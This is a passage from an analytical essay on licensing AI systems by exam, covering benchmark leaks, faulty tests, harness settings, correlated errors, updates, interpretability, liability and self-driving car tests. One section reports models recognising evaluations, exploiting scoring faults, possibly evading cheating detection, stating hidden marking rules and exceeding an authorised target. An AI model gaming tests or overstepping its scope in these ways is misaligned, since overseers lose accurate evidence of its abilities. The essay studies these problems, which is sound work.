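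Finally, an authority needs neither assumption if it draws its test cases at random from the actual work. The zero-failure bound then holds however erratically the system behaves between similar cases, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score predicts results on further questions from the same source. But the authority learns only the average failure rate. It could establish that a system fails on fewer than 1 case in 100 without knowing which cases those will be, so it couldn't tell staff when to check the answer.

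## Whether the system examined is the system in use

Exam boards keep their questions secret, check candidates' identities and post invigilators in the hall. These precautions support the third premise in the argument from an exam pass, that the candidate examined is the one who will practise and that they answered honestly. They work less well for AI systems. A model may have trained on the questions, and it may detect that it is being tested or exploit the scoring. Its supplier may sell it with different tools and settings from those it had in the exam, and may later change thousands of identical copies overnight.

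### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of exam questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without intent to cheat. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, and people quickly copy new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) into other repositories, forums and datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026).

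Suppose a model can correctly answer 55% of exam questions it hasn't seen before, but 30% of the questions on an exam have leaked and it has memorised their answers. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 68.5%. That is above the 65% pass mark of the software testers' exams, even though the model would be right on only 55% of new cases.

In experiments, training a model on benchmark questions can greatly raise its score on them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues mixed benchmark questions into the training text of small models. One model correctly answered 49% of the questions it had never seen, 65% of those it had seen four times, and 96% of those it had seen 144 times.

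But the advantage can fade. When the same researchers added questions to the training data of a larger model, OLMo-7B, its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Further training on fresh text then removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points. Finding an exam question in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the question inflated the score.

It is also unclear how far rewording the questions helps. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained very small models on many copies of a maths test. With about 100 copies, the models scored near the maximum, but they solved almost nothing when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that larger models still benefited from having seen the tasks in training, even after rewording. Each task depended on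 a private fact that a model could otherwise only guess, and was in the training data of only one of two versions of the model. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and a gain of at least 2.8 points remained after every kind of rewording.

A likely explanation is that Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned a short fact that is useful however the question is phrased. Many professional exam questions can be answered with a short fact, so rewording them may not remove the advantage of having seen the originals.

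#### How testers look for leaks

The most direct way to find leaked test questions is to search the training data, but developers often don't release it, and a search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations. Without the data, testers can measure whether a model predicts the exact wording of a question suspiciously well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that these methods also work less well on paraphrases, and that no detector can certify that a model's future training will be free of test questions.

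If a model writes out exam questions that were not in its prompt, that is much stronger evidence of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a leak only if the model reproduced another complete question from the test together with the reference answer.

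Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied the typo "examble" in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, and Tencent's lost 1.3.

This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The detected leaks therefore contributed at most 16.6 points, though undetected leaks in other wording could have added more. The other two models lost few points, which suggests that detectable leaks of this kind explain little of their scores.

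*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) concludes that current methods cannot consistently verify whether a model trained on a benchmark, and that open records of the training data are the most reliable basis for deciding this. Unlike an outside researcher, a licensing authority could demand those records as a condition of entry.

### Leaks and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of models' progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it, because of faulty tests and leaked problems.

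The faulty tests made scores too low. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. A competent programmer who did exactly what the description said would have failed.

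The leaks made scores too high. OpenAI used one model to question three others about the problems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The audit doesn't establish how many problems had leaked or how many points the leaks added.

Leaks can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that was not explicitly in the description, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project had added it. The 31 problems are worth about 6 percentage points, as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 solutions may not have come from leaks, but a gain of that size is hard to interpret.

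OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of its tests reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that aren't broken, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in the older set.

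Faulty tests are a problem with the oracle, and they undermine rigorous testing and exams equally. Contamination is more specific to systems that learn from large amounts of collected text. An ordinary program doesn't learn from published test cases, although its programmers can tune it to them.

An authority could avoid most leaks by writing new questions for every sitting, as exam boards do. It would have to retire each question once a supplier's computers had received it. New questions in a familiar format would still favour a model trained for that format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had a pass rate of 83.8% on 89 programming tasks in their original form, but only 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code. The changed tasks may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that anything leaked.

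### Recognising a test and exploiting the scoring

Human candidates know when they are taking an exam. This does little harm when the exam tests knowledge, since a doctor who doesn't know a drug dose can't produce it by trying to look good. It matters much more when the exam tests conduct, because a system that stops for approval before a risky step during a test might not do so in ordinary use.

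Models can sometimes recognise tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, examines all 2,544 recorded runs of Kimi K3 on the company's own benchmarks and reports that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even where there was none. A model that treats all its work as a test might at least behave consistently, but it could be trying to score well rather than to help a patient.

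GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited the scoring. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

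The result depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

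Counting cheating as failure seems right for a licence, because a client has no use for work that only looks finished. It could be wrong for an authority worried about dangerous abilities, because the resulting score may understate what the system can do when it works honestly. The examiner can also count only the cheating it detects. METR warns that if future models appear to cheat much less, they may have become better at evading detection. A system with a clean exam record may therefore have worked honestly or cheated without being caught.

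METR's evaluation also differs from a professional exam, where candidates don't approve the examiners' report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Rigorous testing has the same weakness if a product can detect the test. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that switched on the full emissions controls only when it detected an emissions test. Engineers had written this behaviour into the software, and investigators could look for it in the code. Nobody knows how to search a neural network for such behaviour with the same confidence. Sifakis's success criterion doesn't help either, because it refers only to observed inputs and outputs, and a scoring program records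 a success when a system exploits it.

### The model and its harness

A score belongs to a model together with its harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much this can matter. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

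| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, low effort scored half as much as no effort, so a tester can't assume that raising a setting that sounds helpful will always improve the score.

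The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is an easy mistake to make. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played with the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison.

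OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its own products use. The company benefits from the higher score, but the principle is right for a licensing exam, provided that the settings are those of the product the supplier wants licensed. If a hospital buys another firm's software built on the same model, that software may use neither setting.

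Rigorous testing has the same problem, and the test context C in Sifakis's framework is there to record it. Aviation deals with it through configuration management, which tracks the exact version of everything the engineers tested. A licence for an AI system would similarly have to specify the model version, its standing instructions, its tools and its settings. A human candidate may also do better with a calculator or an open book, but the examiner can see those.

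### Many copies of one candidate

Testing one copy of a software system gives excellent evidence about every other copy with the same configuration, whereas one doctor's exam result gives no evidence about another doctor. One type certificate can therefore cover a whole fleet, but the copies also share the same faults.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with the same unusual combination of symptoms. If each hospital's doctor independently has a 1% chance of missing the diagnosis, about 10 patients will be misdiagnosed, and more than 20 would be very unusual. Now suppose every hospital uses a copy of one system, and there is a 1% chance that the system always misdiagnoses this combination. The expected number of errors is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000.

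A second opinion also loses its value when it comes from a copy of the same system. Two doctors who each miss 5% of cases, with independent errors, will both miss only 0.25% of cases. Two copies of a system that misses 5% will both miss about 5%. Randomness will make the copies disagree occasionally, but it won't remove a blind spot they share.

Using a different company's model as a check is of limited help, because models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Comparing their answers would alert a user to about 40 of every 100 such questions, instead of 67. More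 accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The paper also found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrates models weaker than itself, partly because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given.

Real doctors aren't independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also make a respectable case that uniformity does less harm than people fear. They argue that if every employer used the same hiring algorithm, the number of people left without jobs would stay the same, because the number of jobs would. This doesn't apply to medicine, where nothing fixes the total number of wrong diagnoses. But they also argue that faults may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, which is relevant to medicine. A supplier that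 corrects a blind spot can correct it in all 1,000 hospitals, whereas a doctor who learns from a mistake improves only one practice. They accept that a variety of algorithms brings in more information, and suggest combining several into one, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

Certified products also have correlated faults. The same software contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Certification addresses such faults through hazard analysis and strict development rules for the most dangerous functions. But people who design exams for individuals have no reason to consider what happens if every successful candidate makes the same mistake on the same day.

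### What an update does to the evidence

Aviation's rules for modified software depend on knowing what a change affects. Further training may change any of a neural network's weights, and the developer can't trace which of the old test results still apply.

Updates can change behaviour a lot. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares Kimi K3 with the later Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 programming tasks. According to an automated judge, the newer model stated hidden marking rules that weren't in its instructions on 9 tasks, and the older model did so on one. OpenAI reports an improvement on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Even so, Sol's results would have been a poor guide to Astra's behaviour. How much Astra's zero can show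 also depends on the size of the test.

An authority could respond to an update with re-examination, regression testing or monitoring. Re-examination is the most familiar, and using new questions avoids leaks from the previous exam, but a short exam can easily miss a decline. If an update doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the old version would make two mistakes on average in 200 new questions, and the updated version would still have roughly a one in four chance of making two or fewer.

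Regression testing runs the old test cases on the new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose the old version passed 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 960. The total has risen by 10, but the new version might have fixed 30 old failures and introduced 20 new ones, which only a case-by-case comparison reveals. This is Sifakis's replacement test applied to two versions of one product, and the new version fails it. An authority needn't reject the update for that reason, but it should look at the 20 cases before deciding. The method can't find faults outside the old cases, and a supplier that sees those cases repeatedly may tune its system to them, so the authority would have to keep at least some of them secret.

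Monitoring follows the system in actual use, with its real tools and cases. It is the only one of these methods that gets more powerful as the number of copies grows. If all the copies together handle 100,000 cases a day, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 will occur about ten times on the first day. But somebody has to notice the fault, which is difficult if the correct diagnosis emerges months later, and by then patients may have been harmed. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models' internal use with bringing relevant incidents to light. It also thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading such monitoring.

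The three methods work best together. A supplier could run the regression tests after every change, including a change of settings, and have the system examined again when it replaces the model. It could then release the update to a few hospitals while keeping the old version ready to restore. If the new version had a blind spot, it would reach perhaps 10 hospitals instead of 1,000 before anyone noticed the problem.

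## Whether judgement and accountability can be presumed

The fourth premise in the argument from an exam pass is that the authority can presume judgement, respect for norms and accountability. These matter most in situations that no exam covers, when a driver or a doctor has to act and no rule fits. Sifakis bases much of his 2026 case against licensing AI systems by exam on this premise, and he illustrates it with two thought experiments.

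### The driving test and the medical exam

Suppose an AI system passes the driving test that people take. The examiner has watched it for perhaps half an hour on ordinary roads, just as they would a human learner. The human learner gets a licence because the examiner presumes the qualities that the test doesn't show, from a mental model of the world to ethical judgement.

Sifakis expects that an AI system could do as well as human students in final medical exams. He doesn't dispute its medical knowledge, but he would not let it practise even if it passed. He thinks it lacks empathy, judgement, accountability and the ability to explain and justify its decisions, none of which multiple-choice questions test.

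Both examples rely on the same reasoning. The authority trusts human candidates with whatever the exam leaves out because it presumes that they understand the work, know the norms and face punishment if they break them. A machine that passes hasn't shown any of this, and nobody has grounds to presume it, so the pass doesn't justify a licence.

In this form, the argument is fairly strong. Sifakis's bolder claim, that the machine has none of the driver's attributes, is doubtful even for cars. In 2023 Sifakis noted that an autopilot can combine its sensor readings with stored maps. That is a kind of model of the world, and programmers can also write traffic rules into the software.

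### Behavioural and cognitive properties

Sifakis distinguishes two kinds of property to explain what the exam misses. Behavioural properties, such as safety, security and usefulness, concern what a system does, so an observer can define them from inputs and outputs alone. Cognitive properties concern how the system decides, for example whether it respects norms and how well it chooses its goals.

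His example is an agent that asserts that the Earth is flat. Someone who hears only the assertion can't tell whether the agent is lying or doesn't know any better. In his notation, agent x is dishonest if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

which means that x asserts p while knowing that p is false. An observer can check the first half by listening. For the second half, according to Sifakis, the observer needs access to the agent's knowledge base, its store of what it knows.

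A jury in a fraud trial can't inspect the defendant's memory, so it infers what he knew from his emails and what he told other people. The same method works to some extent for a language model. In the test by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised its own failed rhyme, which was evidence that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it when it chose the word. The formula also doesn't require an intention to deceive, so an actor who claims on stage to be the King of Denmark would count as dishonest.

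Sifakis's formula for irresponsible action has a more serious problem:

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

Here N is the set of norms in the agent's knowledge base, and the agent acts irresponsibly if it does something it knows these norms prohibit. Sifakis doesn't hold it responsible if it doesn't know, so a system with no stored norms could never act irresponsibly. The law is stricter with people. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, and a doctor can be liable for a mistake that a competent doctor would have avoided, even if this doctor didn't know better.

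Sifakis himself narrows the gap in discussing machines with built-in norms. He says developers can equip an agent with rules against running red lights or lying, and that a failure to follow them is then a breach of safety. An authority can therefore require that a car never enter a junction on red, and test this like any other behavioural property, without having to find out whether the car respects the law. But this works only for norms that somebody has written down. If nobody has specified when a car may cross a red light to let an ambulance past, the authority must again rely on the driver's judgement.

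### The Chinese room

Sifakis's conclusion combines three claims: machines lack understanding, their behaviour can't prove that they understand, and nobody can hold them to account. These claims need to be assessed separately, because a machine could understand medicine perfectly and still have no licence that could be revoked.

He cites an argument about understanding that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's own summary. Searle imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the book to pass out correct answers. He appears to understand Chinese but doesn't understand a word. A computer also just manipulates symbols by rules,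 so Searle concludes that no computer understands a language merely by running a program.

Such a room could pass a medical exam set in Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that it would understand nothing, but they rejected his general conclusion. They pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. They thought that the room used the wrong kind of computation, and that a network organised more like a brain could understand.

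The argument also fits badly with Sifakis's own proposal. He wants agents whose goals, norms and values are stored in an explicit knowledge base that an inspector can read. Searle's room is similar, with a database of symbols and written rules for using them. Searle was originally criticising the work of Roger Schank's team at Yale, whose programs relied on hand-built background information. If Searle is right, Sifakis's agent would understand no more than a language model does. An explicit knowledge base could still make an agent easier to check, which is a good reason to want one.

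### What behaviour can show

Critics asked Searle how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He replied that the issue was what we attribute to people, not how we know that they have it, and that a system can produce the right outputs without understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this reply may be too short. We would presumably accept fluent conversation as evidence that a visiting alien understood us, without first examining its brain. Anyone who rejects the same evidence for a machine has to explain why.

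For a licensing authority, the claim that behaviour can never show understanding is too strong. It would rule out exams, but also every test in Sifakis's framework for rigorous testing, because his success criterion refers only to observed inputs and outputs. In 2023 Sifakis offered his replacement test as an operational definition of intelligence. Under that test, a machine that succeeded wherever a doctor did could replace the doctor. In 2026 he would not let the machine practise on the basis of its behaviour. The two positions are compatible only if the success criterion leaves out something important, and then he needs to explain how anyone observes it in a doctor.

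He doesn't apply the claim consistently either. He counts rationality among the cognitive properties, and he cites the simulated autopilots that failed easier cases as evidence that AI drivers aren't rational. So behaviour can at least show that a system lacks a cognitive property.

Good behaviour can also give strong support to a presumption of judgement. Sifakis objects to testing a car's ethics with "trolley problems", in which it must choose whom to hit, because the choice may be random and the autopilot may be unaware of any alternative. Repeating the test can make chance an unlikely explanation. If a car faces 20 different choices between a group and a single person, the odds of it sparing the group every time by chance are about one in a million. The car might still be avoiding large objects instead of people, so the testers could next make it choose between a person and an empty van.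 Each such test excludes one explanation that would be dangerous on a real road, but the testers can't exclude them all.

Authorities haven't solved this problem for people either, but they have long records of how successful candidates go on to behave. Lawyers' disciplinary records, for example, give a rough idea of how often the presumption is wrong. An authority could collect similar records for AI systems, although they might not predict a system's behaviour after a major update.

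### Looking inside the model

Sifakis's claim that current AI systems give no access to their internal knowledge is no longer quite true. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network produces its answers from the numbers inside it. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, their methods can test whether a model relies on internal representations of the world, which its behaviour cannot reveal.

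One of the clearest examples in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from games of Othello. It never saw a board or the rules. A single move can flip many pieces, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model still reliably proposed legal moves, even after an opening that appeared in none of its training games. The researchers had removed every game that began with that opening, about a quarter of all possible games.

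The researchers then trained probes, small programs for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. With one probe for each of the 64 squares, they could tell almost perfectly whether the square was empty, belonged to the player about to move, or belonged to the opponent. Information can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so they also altered the model's internal record of the board, for example by changing a piece from black to white. The model then proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it must have been using this record to choose its moves.

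Similar interventions work on commercial models. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

These results are good evidence against the view that language models only match word patterns. They also suggest that an inspector could sometimes check "knows(x, ¬p)" directly. But an Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and the researchers knew the right answer for every square. Nobody has a comparable answer key for everything a model might represent about a patient. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb were enough. Even proof that a model has the relevant knowledge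 wouldn't guarantee that it will use it in the next case.

The limits are greater for a claim that something is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. If inspectors examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Explanations that look convincing can also be incomplete. One group published an explanation of networks trained on one type of algebra in 2023, a second published a rival explanation in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues add that the current tools have given automated auditing systems no clear advantage over simply questioning the model.

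Even an accurate lie detector would be hard to use if lies were rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and that one answer in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 999 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The probe could help a hospital decide which answers to check, but it couldn't support a finding that the system was dishonest.

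Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that there is often no guarantee that a model's explanation reflects how it reached the decision. People's explanations can be wrong too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A colleague can still check whether a doctor's stated reasons justify a treatment, whatever prompted it, and can check a model's reasons in the same way.

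### Accountability when there is nobody to punish

The point about punishment is harder to answer. A person who breaks the rules may lose money, freedom or reputation, and will suffer from the loss. Sifakis argues that punishing a machine would amount to giving it negative scores in a fictional value system. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of understanding, and it seems right for current systems.

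The usual reply is to hold a person or company liable, as the law does for other products. Nobody expected the software in the Boeing 737 MAX to be held accountable for the crashes. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, asks whether an AI program is legally a product, subject to legislation on product design, or a service, to which the law of negligence applies. A product claim typically depends on whether the product was defective, and a negligence claim on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. The classification can decide a case because a careful developer can still produce a defective system.

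Corporate liability can serve many of the purposes of personal accountability. Injured patients can claim compensation, and a large company can usually pay more than an individual could. An authority can also withdraw a product, which stops every copy at once. Liability also covers failures that no single machine caused. Sifakis describes a fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours because each followed its own route-planning program. The company that runs the fleet can change the program, whereas punishing one car would be pointless.

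Liability doesn't replace the professional's personal stake at the moment of decision. A doctor about to prescribe an unusual dose knows that she will have to answer for it, and may check again. A developer's incentives act earlier, when the system is designed, and depend on average costs. Suppose a fault injures ten patients a year, each gets $100,000 in compensation, and a repair costs $5 million. A company that considered only three years of compensation would save $2 million by leaving the fault alone. It would save even more if some patients never discovered what had injured them. Fines or the threat of losing the licence could change that calculation if the authority made them severe enough.

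Making the operator liable improves safety only if the operator can prevent harm. In 2023 Sifakis pointed out that the human supervisor of a self-driving car may not have time to take control when the autopilot signals them to. A doctor who has to approve hundreds of machine-written reports a day is in a similar position, so making the doctor liable would not make patients safer.

Insurance has a different weakness. Insurers set premiums largely from past claims, which a new system doesn't have, and identical copies can all fail together. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, if each misdiagnosis led to $100,000 in compensation, the expected total would be $1 million with either independent doctors or copies of one system. But with the copies, the insurer could owe $100 million at once. An insurer with that much at risk would at least have a strong reason to demand good tests.

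### When reliability is enough

For a narrow task, reliability alone may be enough. People rely on calculators without asking whether they understand arithmetic or fear punishment. When GPT-4.1 checked filing dates and fees for Polish appeals, its users needed correct answers but did not need it to exercise judgement.

Many people seem to draw a similar line. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate AI systems. Two explained themselves truthfully, but one reasoned like a thoughtful person and the other in an unfamiliar way. The third could give no accurate explanation. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. The survey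 doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for human-like reasoning, or whether such reasoning is safer.

Sifakis calls the argument that AI systems are "good enough" for certain applications "a dangerous lure". If nobody can verify the cognitive properties that trust requires, he says, we shouldn't deploy the system "in contexts where trust is essential". He is right if "good enough" means only a high average score. But certification also accepts products as good enough for a stated purpose, given evidence for each requirement. The failure rate he sets for safety-critical tasks is such a standard.

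His rule also allows for contexts where trust is not essential. Trust seems to matter most where unforeseen cases are common and nobody can correct a bad decision in time. Checking a filing date involves neither problem, so measured reliability and a liable supplier may be enough. Emergency medicine and city driving involve both, so an authority could restrict the system to conditions where unforeseen cases are rare, or require a human supervisor with enough time and information to intervene. If neither is practical, the authority should refuse the licence.

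Sifakis's objection therefore still holds with regard to evidence and responsibility. Passing an exam gives an authority no reason to presume that a machine has the judgement it would presume in a person, and a liable company can only partly replace a professional who personally answers for each decision. The claim that machines understand nothing is much weaker, but the authority can refuse a licence without relying on it.

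## Driving tests and pilot qualification for autonomous systems

Cars are an obvious candidate for licensing by examination because there is already a familiar test for human drivers. Sifakis thinks passing it should not qualify an AI system to drive on the road. But other researchers have argued for a driving test for machines, and a group at the University of Michigan has built one.

### Arguments for a licensing test

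Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* that a self-driving car should have to pass a test before it may operate in all conditions. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability, as people do. At the time, some prototypes had trouble in rain and snow, and some occasionally crossed the centre line on curves even in good weather.

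They also thought the test should cover skills that the human test leaves out. Examiners check a learner's eyesight but not whether the learner can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because everybody can. A car could pass the eyesight check and still drive into a flooded road because it didn't recognise the hazard.

A more awkward problem is that good drivers break the law. They go slightly over the speed limit, and joining a fast motorway at exactly the limit can be dangerous. By 2015, developers were already programming cars to cut corners and edge into intersections, to drive more like people. Sivak and Schoettle ask but don't answer whether a car would pass the test by obeying the law or by breaking it. Until that question is answered, the examiner has no oracle for judging such cases.

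They were more doubtful about graduated licensing, the American system in which young drivers progress from a supervised permit to a restricted licence and then a full one. It assumes that practice in easy conditions prepares a driver for harder ones, but daytime driving won't help a car that lacks the sensors for driving at night. In their view, a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't. They would accept a restricted licence only if the manufacturer itself limited the car, for example by excluding night and snow. After an update, the car could take an unrestricted test.

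The either-or claim is too simple, because a system can handle a situation most of the time but not always. In the Michigan tests described below, one autopilot avoided a collision in 39 of 46 cases in which a neighbouring car drifted into its lane. Sivak and Schoettle also overlook a second purpose of graduated licensing. A year of easy driving gives the authority information about the car, even if it does not improve the car's driving.

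### Mcity's two tests

Mcity is a mock town at the University of Michigan with traffic lights and roundabouts, where companies and researchers test self-driving vehicles. Its directors, Henry Liu and Greg McGuire, propose two tests for these vehicles in *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*, published in The Hill. A Driver Licensing Test, with roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios, would check basic competence on the road. A separate Driving Intelligence Test would test the software in the most dangerous situations.

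Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried a smaller version on Autoware.Universe, the latest release of one of the open-source autopilots from the earlier experiments on easier and harder manoeuvres. They first defined its operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work) as daytime driving on city streets with a 30 mph limit, in sunny or cloudy weather.

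#### The licensing test

The researchers chose 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of crashes in such conditions. In one of them, another car cuts in front of the test car. The researchers took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and recorded how hard human drivers braked. They then graded each possible cut-in by how hard the test car would have to brake to avoid a crash. They classed a case as high-risk if fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers had braked that hard, and discarded any case that required harder braking than people had ever managed.

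Autoware ran each case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant that it failed the case. These are some of the results:

| Scenario | Cases without a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 of 50 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 7 of 33 |
| Autoware turns left | 53 of 53 |
| Oncoming car turns left across Autoware's path | 36 of 57 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 of 40 |
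| Another car joins the roundabout | 19 of 74 |
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 0 of 51 |

Autoware generally handled its own manoeuvres better than other people's, though it crashed in 11 of 37 right turns. Some failures involved little danger at first. In one, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away, far enough for Autoware to stop, but it braked late and weakly and hit them.

Across all 14 scenarios, Autoware avoided a collision in 499 of 723 cases, or 69%. That would pass the software testers' exams, which have a 65% pass mark. Under Mcity's much stricter rule, one failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios, so it failed the test.

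The researchers also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on the real track, sending a dummy car and a dummy child into its path on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. The researchers presented this only as a demonstration that the method works on a commercial car. That is sensible, because ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on cases of the same kind.

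#### The intelligence test

The second test estimates a crash rate. According to Michigan records, human drivers crash about three times per million miles, so a realistic simulation would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues first built simulated traffic whose drivers crash about as often as real ones (2.93 times per million miles). They then made the other drivers behave dangerously much more often and corrected for this when calculating the crash rate. For example, if a real driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities and a simulated one does so once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

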